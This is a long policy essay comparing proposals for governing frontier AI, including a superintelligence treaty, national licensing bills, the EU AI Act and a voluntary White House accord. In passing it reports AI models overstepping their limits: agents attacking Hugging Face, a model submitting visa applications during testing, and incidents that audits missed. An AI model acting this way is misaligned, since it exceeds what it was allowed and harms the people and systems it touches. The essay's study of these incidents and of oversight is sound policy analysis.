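Within 120 days, each state would have to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and give the agency a register of the location, type and serial number of every chip in them. The state would update the register every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until the agency certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips and run permitted models on them, while the agency used inspectors, cameras and power measurements to check for forbidden training. The agency would also track new chips from the factory.

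Limits on compute would lose their effect without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after a little over four years of research. Sixteen chips could then do in a week the kind of training that the treaty was meant to forbid.

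The book's version therefore restricts research into better methods for training frontier models, training spread across many small sites, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips or ways to make them. The agency would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues narrow the rule to work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. They explicitly permit research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis.

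### What happens to a state that breaks the rules

A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If it is not satisfied, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which the host must open within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

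The treaty also permits what it calls Protective Actions. If a member has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy its data centre by military force. Except in emergencies, it must try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must also state its reasons publicly and stop when the threat ends.

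The attacking state does not need the Council's permission, but the Council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Under the definitions, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A training run costing little more than a million dollars could therefore be legal grounds for an attack in the last resort.

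A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but first it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The state remains a possible target afterward.

### Prohibition as the default

An inspectorate lets companies go ahead by default, while the licensing that Bengio wants would let them earn permission. MIRI's agency would work much like a licensing authority for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Above that, it would ban the training of new general-purpose models, even if the developer promised a hundred hacking tests, outside evaluators and a published vote before release. The ban would depend on what scientists know about controlling superintelligence rather than on how carefully one company behaves.

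Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the ban may include a field of safety research with years of demonstrated success, broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

The first two conditions would be hard to meet. The paper also says that the hardest safety problems will probably appear only in very advanced systems, which the treaty would forbid anyone to build. Researchers would have to build their track record on weaker models and then persuade governments that the results apply to stronger ones.

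### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that a halt would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million over a ten-year halt, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation when refusing it is also dangerous.

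In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 if it is launched successfully. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, average life expectancy rises when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The formula compares averages. At a risk of 96%, everyone would almost certainly die, yet the average would still go up because success, though unlikely, would add so many years of life. The formula also counts only people alive now, and Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths will accept far less risk.

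When Bostrom's model includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually under ten years. The delay is longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow, and if research achieves almost nothing, the best choice can be never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares believe roughly that the risk is very high and research is slow, so much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about the model's inputs.

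The remaining disagreement is about when to stop. Under many settings of his model, Bostrom would move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. An audit before deployment would come at the right time under that plan. Scher and colleagues had already rejected waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A late pause would also leave governments guarding a dangerous model that already exists, and there would be many more chips in the world.

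MIRI responds to the concern about lost benefits by saying that people could keep using today's models and build narrow tools for medicine and science. This would preserve some of the benefits Bostrom wants, but the largest ones depend on superintelligence. MIRI concedes that setting the threshold too low would give up a great deal of value.

### Watching chips and researchers

Sixteen H100s are about as many as a well-funded university lab owns, so the register would have to cover far more than the large companies. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 such chips would be easy for states to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

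To enforce the research ban, states would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The paper counts about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, 70,000 people at the top conferences and perhaps tens of millions with basic technical knowledge. It calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defends it as necessary, with the aim of keeping the damage almost entirely within AI. It predicts that most researchers would obey the law and, in its view, only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. This is plausible for large projects, but the paper acknowledges that a handful of people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

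American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private researcher. The paper cites this as a precedent but notes that the courts never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

Some critics fear that all this monitoring would help authoritarian governments. The authors reply that the alternative is worse, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. That reply assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and the authors doubt anyone is on track to build one. It should persuade people who are optimistic about safety research more than people who share MIRI's fears.

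### States outside the treaty

A state that refused to join would lose access to new AI chips and might face an attack if it trained a large model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, that leaders who understood the danger would want to join, because they don't want to die either. They accept that a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction might take the gamble, and say the great powers should then make clear that they would use force. Abecassis, who co-wrote the paper, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition.

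Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a state outside the treaty has made no such promise and may retaliate. A coalition could probably deter a small country. Threatening the US or China would be far more dangerous, and the treaty cannot work if either stays out. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes are good evidence that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that force would stop an AI programme. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons under sanctions.

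### What could defeat the plan

When their paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe AI in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still acknowledged that governments lacked the political will to sign a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss, and sketches a gradual route. The US and China would first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI and would start tracking chips at home. Later they would notify each other of large training runs, then negotiate binding limits while jointly testing ways to check compliance. Governments that want only an inspectorate could support most of the early steps.

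The authors thought the scheme would be enough to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it at once, but they also concede that technical progress could weaken it. New methods that need less compute, or that get more out of a finished model, would undermine limits on training.

The exemption for older models is a growing problem too. In August 2025, the authors judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. Companies have since trained far more capable models, including those behind the attacks of 2026, and use them to help build their successors. A treaty that took effect now would leave those models in use. By the authors' reasoning, the agency would then have to control how people use them as well as what people train, and the authors warn that checking this could become impossible.

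## The case for national regulators first, joined later by a coalition

A treaty like MIRI's needs both the US and China, so others who want binding rules would rather start with one legislature. Most of the leading developers are American, so Congress could order them to submit to tests, and courts could punish those that refuse, without any other government's agreement.

An international body would probably need national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states' aviation authorities, which works because nearly every state has one. An AI agency designed the same way would have little to audit in the United States, where no federal statute gives a regulator power over frontier models.

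The US government has been making regulatory decisions anyway. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the White House asked Anthropic in the spring of 2026 not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because officials feared that the wrong people would use its hacking skills. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for deciding when to do so. Anthropic could have refused, but that would have harmed its relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Under a well-drafted statute, a company would know beforehand which findings could stop a release, and it could challenge the decision in court.

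### An aviation regulator for AI

For several years Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures, disclose their tests and report serious incidents. He thought nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might burden companies without reducing the real risks. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this stage was over, because the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten banks and infrastructure. He wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI much as it regulates aircraft.

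The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground the aircraft later. Amodei's equivalent has four main parts:

- Every model above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory tests by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner.
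- The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations could do it under government authorisation and inspection.
- Developers would have to protect the files that hold their models' internal numbers, hire people to attack their defences, and report incidents promptly.

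Amodei gives no figure for the threshold and does not define an unacceptable risk. His comparison holds better for the regulator's powers than for its tests. Engineers know from decades of crash investigations what breaks a wing, but there is no accepted test for whether people could lose control of a model, and Anthropic's own audits missed the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents. The power to block also applied to release, but the models in those incidents were still being tested.

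### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, eight days before Amodei's essay. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, and asked what each provision would need in order to work.

The blueprint centres on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had proposed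 an international agency that could restrict deployment, a stronger power than the company sought for CAISI in 2026.

Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice. Bad publicity and lawsuits may be enough to discipline a company in ordinary cases, but they can't undo a catastrophe. The deadline rule makes this worse because oversight would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This seems a fair compromise because a company has reason to fear an agency that can stop a product by doing nothing, and a time limit removes most of that fear.

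Many of the other provisions depend on definitions or methods that nobody has produced:

- "Severe risk" determines what companies must evaluate, which whistleblowers the law protects and when a developer is liable, but OpenAI does not define it.
- Companies would report "critical safety incidents". Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.
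- Companies could publish transparency reports soon, because templates exist. But each company would write its own report and choose what to black out. Khan would have it file a complete copy confidentially with a regulator.
- CAISI would measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. No agreed measure exists, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the companies it would be measuring. Khan warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous".

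Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to build up a market of private assessors. There are roughly five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them instead, perhaps sooner and more independently. The same doubt applies to the private testers in Amodei's scheme.

The order in which Congress acted would matter as much as the content. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Congress can override a state law in a day, but evaluation methods take years to build. If it overrode state laws before those methods were ready, companies could spend years under neither state nor federal rules.

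The blueprint also suggests, less prominently, that federal agencies refuse to use frontier models that have not passed a recognised safety evaluation. This could work faster because the government already controls what it buys and would need no new authority, though it would still need the evaluation.

### Who may agree to slow down

By September Amodei no longer thought that testing finished models was enough. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* were that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments, though the steps did not have to come strictly in that order. The coordination among democracies included common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

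In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. Trying would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, so he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend them on safety.

The second step has a legal problem, which Amodei acknowledged and left to governments. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" for companies that collaborate on safety, and Khan reads this as a request for an exemption. Such exemptions exist for sharing technical signs of a cyberattack, but an agreement about when to release products is much closer to ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's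 request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the industry policing itself at all. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a better argument against companies setting the pace than against limiting it. If an agency set the limit, companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with one another, and they would have less need for an exemption.

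### Five principles for a law

Amodei moved in that direction on 30 November, when he published what he called an early outline of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles, which Michael Parekh set out in his newsletter on AI and investment, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*; Parekh, 2026). Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

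| Principle | What the law would do | What lawmakers would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | What a good assessment contains, and what follows from a bad one |
| Testing and auditing | Have an agency or licensed third parties test models; let the government block a release or a training run | Which result justifies a block, and how a company can appeal |
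| Embedded evaluators | Place outsiders inside companies, as bank supervisors do | Who appoints and pays them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one | How much more capable is "significantly", and which work counts as improvement |
| Pacing | Block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | How to measure whether safety has kept up |

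The second principle closes the gap in the June proposal by letting the government act before release. Amodei wants it to act through a defined administrative process, to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, remarks that this power and the capability thresholds together come close to a licence to train. In that respect, Amodei has moved some way towards MIRI's position, though not towards its fixed ceiling on compute. He had considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The thresholds depend on the measurements that Khan found missing.

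The speed limit would have more effect the faster the field moved. If a company finished a significantly better model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of research for half its time as the company's best. If it finished one every three months, its research would always rely on the previous model. A company might avoid the limit by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant". It could also relabel some of its research as safety work if the law had the same exemption as Anthropic's own version, which allows a new model to do safety and security research immediately.

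Anthropic's wait is only 14 days, though this is an experiment and may be extended (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart explains the difference, because a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. A law would make all the companies wait.

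OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. In Parekh's account, Altman and Brockman specify no role for government and no means of enforcement.

Amodei disagrees with OpenAI's blueprint on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with companies still liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the regulations. Mowshowitz supports both positions but doubts the premise of the whole outline, that careful operation can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the premise is wrong, a regulator could confirm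 that a company had followed every procedure and still not know whether its model was safe.

There is also reason to doubt how hard Anthropic will push. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, then one of the main bills in Congress, and argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to block. Amodei's outline came six weeks later and is far stricter. The text that Anthropic's lobbyists hand out in 2027 will be a better guide to what the company wants than either essay.

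### What is already law

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Act's heaviest duties fall on developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk, who must test the models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling.

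The Act counts against the claim that binding rules must begin where the companies are, because the EU regulates Californian companies through their European customers. But the Commission has less power earlier in a model's development. It can keep a finished model out of Europe but cannot halt a training run in California. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests behind the 2026 incidents. The Commission seems ready to test that argument, since Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

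In the US, binding rules on frontier AI have come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, while Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others proposed the FRONTIER Act, with audits, incident reports and risk assessments that varied with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had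 reached the House floor.

Campaigners wanted more than reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to the Senate on 16 September to ask for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the leading proposals had reversed their position on that point in six months. They differ in what else they would do:

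- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

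None of the three is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but Parekh notes that a bill would still need the president's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after signing. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, a year after the latest date in Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet. National law is faster than a treaty, but it may still come too late to address the danger its supporters describe.

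### Whether a coalition could grow into a global body

Amodei's June essay also proposes extending national rules abroad through a coalition of democracies. Members would adopt compatible safety standards, so that companies would not face conflicting demands and regulators could learn from one another. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment while denying them to adversaries, defend each other against hostile AI, and spread the economic benefits of AI. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect their citizens against the state's own use of AI. Like-minded democracies would join first, and others could follow once they met the standards. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but failing that, he wants democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain committed to repression.

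Anthropic argues for this order in *2028 AI leadership* on the grounds that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for it. Amodei says the US is rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and a wider lead would also let American companies slow down for longer without losing first place. He relies on export controls to maintain that lead.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the coalition as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China might well respond by racing harder. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts Amodei's account of the danger and argues that governance must therefore extend beyond the coalition.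 It proposes a UN process on verification, and would give the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition.

Each side has a historical precedent. The Financial Action Task Force began in 1989 as an initiative of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and China joined in 2007. CoCom, a committee through which Western states kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, never admitted the Soviet Union, which collapsed before the committee closed in 1994. Amodei's coalition would set common standards, as the task force does, and withhold technology, as CoCom did.

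China could adopt a testing standard without changing its political system, but it could not meet Amodei's conditions for joining the coalition. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, whose foreign ministers signed the September call for control of frontier AI, might struggle to meet them too. Under these conditions, the coalition is unlikely to grow into a global body.

Amodei treats China separately in November. He wants the US to coordinate with it directly on safety while keeping the export controls, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. These steps suggest that limited cooperation can survive a dispute over chips. Inspections would be a harder test of that cooperation, because inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would also learn how well the export controls were working, and China would have good reason to keep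 them out.

A coalition that wanted to leave room for a global body could publish its testing standards for any country to adopt, and let Chinese developers that met them sell in member states. It could do both while keeping its chip controls. The standards might then spread even if no more countries joined the coalition.

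## The case for voluntary commitments and against central control

A coalition can publish testing standards, but a government has to decide whether to make companies follow them. The Trump administration would rather leave most safety decisions to the companies. Some of the companies and many people who build open-source AI agree, for different reasons, a few of which conflict.

### What a regulator would need to know

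To license a model, a regulator has to judge whether it is safe enough. Most of the people able to judge work for the company that built it, and they may have learned what they know only weeks earlier. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump, after meeting company heads at the White House on 29 September 2026, said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". A company's engineers can also change a safeguard within days of a worrying test, while a regulator may need a year to consult on a new rule, publish it and defend it in court.

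Rules written early also lock in early mistakes. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters the same day that advances in the technology had helped make a House task force's proposals obsolete. The task force reported in December 2024, so a law built on its proposals would have been out of date in less than two years. Compute thresholds have a similar problem. The EU's threshold counts only the operations used to train a model, but developers can now get much better answers from a finished model by giving it more computation when it runs.

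This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against inspections, because an inspector can read logs and question staff without knowing the right safeguard in advance. Companies have also known less about their own models than the argument assumes. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its incidents. A regulator might have done no better, but these delays are a reason not to rely on the companies alone.

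### One authority for the whole world

A body that could block any frontier model would have a large say in which countries and companies got the technology. Its mistakes would be hard to show, because no country could make a different decision for comparison. Under separate national regulators, a country that refused a useful medical model could watch its neighbours use it safely and change its mind.

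The largest companies might also end up running the authority. Few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them work for those companies or may want to later. The authority would need their help to write its tests, and a company that helped write a test would probably pass it easily.

Governments could also misuse the power to review AI models. In May 2026 the White House called off a ceremony for Trump to sign an order on reviewing models before release. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had reportedly warned him that voluntary review could "harden into de facto licensing", which a later administration might use against its opponents. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the review as voluntary.

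People who want regulation can reply that a few companies already hold this power and that governments already interfere. Even without a licensing law, officials asked Anthropic that spring to limit access to Mythos, and in June an export-control decision cut off European users. Sacks's worry about political abuse applies at least as well to informal pressure, because a company has no clear way to appeal it. Secrecy makes this worse. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for the voluntary reviews.

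This objection to central control is stronger against a global body than against a national one. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule its regulators, but OpenAI's 2023 proposal doesn't name anyone who could overrule the international agency. The objection is weak against Chesterman and Hall's agency, which would not block anything.

### Open models and new entrants

A licence could require a developer to watch how customers use a model, or to switch it off if something goes wrong. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download, can do neither after release, so a licence with those conditions would effectively ban open models.

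Licensing also has fixed costs. Suppose an annual audit and the staff to handle it cost $20 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%.

Most proposals try to avoid this by covering only models above a high threshold. That protects small developers today, but open models are getting larger too. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1, an open model released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. A regulator could raise the threshold every year, but it would then exempt models as dangerous as those that prompted the rules. Open developers cannot recall a model after releasing it, which makes licensing hard for them but is also the best reason to test an open model before its release.

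### Who holds which part

Trump's main concern is the race with China. On the day of the White House meeting, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). His administration does accept some regulation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, favours regulating AI sector by sector, such as by having a medical regulator deal with medical AI.

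The administration is firmer about international bodies. It opposed new global structures at the UN, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents rejecting global governance as part of achieving "real AI sovereignty". The administration has also persuaded all the G20's members, including China and Russia, to endorse the Carolina Principles, which are not binding but encourage governments to avoid creating new regulatory agencies. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles in December 2026, which will make it harder for Britain to win support for independent checks when it takes over the presidency in 2027.

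Sacks is more worried about licensing itself and which companies would gain from it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that safety and innovation do not conflict, since companies can build safety technology alongside new abilities. Nvidia sells the chips that a limit on compute would ration, so it has a clear commercial interest in the question.

In a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that open models would be safer because many people could examine them and because they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He described the voluntary promises of September 2026 as "a start", which does not rule out regulation later.

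Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also worries about concentrated power, but in companies as much as in governments. He asked the Security Council to consider requiring companies to share records of what their agents do, which would be a binding rule of the kind Trump opposes. Trump also wants openness to help the US keep its lead, while Delangue wants it to spread the technology.

### The White House Accord

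Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord covers today's frontier models. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

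Trump published the text, one page plus the signatures, on his social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training as well as in deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems.
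2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord's first layer covers training, so it applies earlier than a rule about release would. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

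| Deadline | Promise | Could an outsider tell if a company broke it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly; a company could rename a team it already has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company has to name the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
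| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | No; a company that tried and failed has kept its word |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House also calls the January standards "minimum internal standards". If each company writes its own, six auditors could approve six different levels of safety. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, and having them would make an auditor's report more useful.

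A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A committee of the company's own board reviews compliance. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October, but the accord creates no legal duties for it to enforce. The task force can still respond to particular events. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces its first "action" to an Anthropic model that, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications during testing.

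Courts may put more pressure on the companies than the task force does. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and a plaintiff in a later case could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as an achievement in itself, while Amodei called it only "a start".

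OpenAI provided evidence for both sides that week. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, without an order from any regulator. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had ignored the warnings. A company that polices itself can stop when it sees a danger, but the employees who first notice the danger may not have the authority to make that decision.

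### Do companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Sacks made this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason, since the state can keep out competitors in ways that no company can. If Stigler's theory explains the AI companies' behaviour, they should:

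- ask for rules with high fixed costs, which hurt small rivals most;
- resist rules that limit their own sales or expose them to lawsuits;
- seek influence over the tests they will have to pass;
- lobby for weaker laws than they call for in public.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law fits these predictions fairly well. Under it, the company would keep the final decision on releases, federal law would override stricter state laws, and the government would develop a key measurement with the companies being measured. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October fits the last prediction, since critics found it much weaker than Amodei's essays.

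Other evidence does not fit the claim that Anthropic is trying to protect its sales. Amodei's outline for a law covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would pay nothing. It would also let the government block Anthropic's own models and leave the company open to lawsuits even after it had followed the rules, which a company with that aim would not normally ask for.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues that the theory of regulatory capture does not fit a call for a pause. Captured regulation normally helps the leading companies keep selling and keeps others out. A pause does nearly the reverse, because the leaders have to stop improving their products while companies behind them catch up.

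That convincingly answers the charge that companies want to shut out rivals, but they may have another financial motive. Companies that spend enormous sums to outdo each other could all save money by agreeing to slow down, much as members of a cartel gain by producing less. Hanley and Rao suspect something like this. But a cartel only works if outsiders cannot overtake its members, so it matters whether companies that want to slow down also want to hold back competitors behind them. Amodei does want export controls on China, for reasons of security as well as competition.

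Tabarrok's argument is also a weaker defense of the companies than it seems, because their leaders have not asked for a full pause. Amodei rejects one, and the wait of 60 to 90 days in his outline would cost Anthropic far less than a halt. The argument better supports the sincerity of someone who asks to stop altogether. In any case, a company can gain from a rule that is also good for the public. Lawmakers can check a draft bill for fixed costs on small developers without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

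### How companies kept earlier promises

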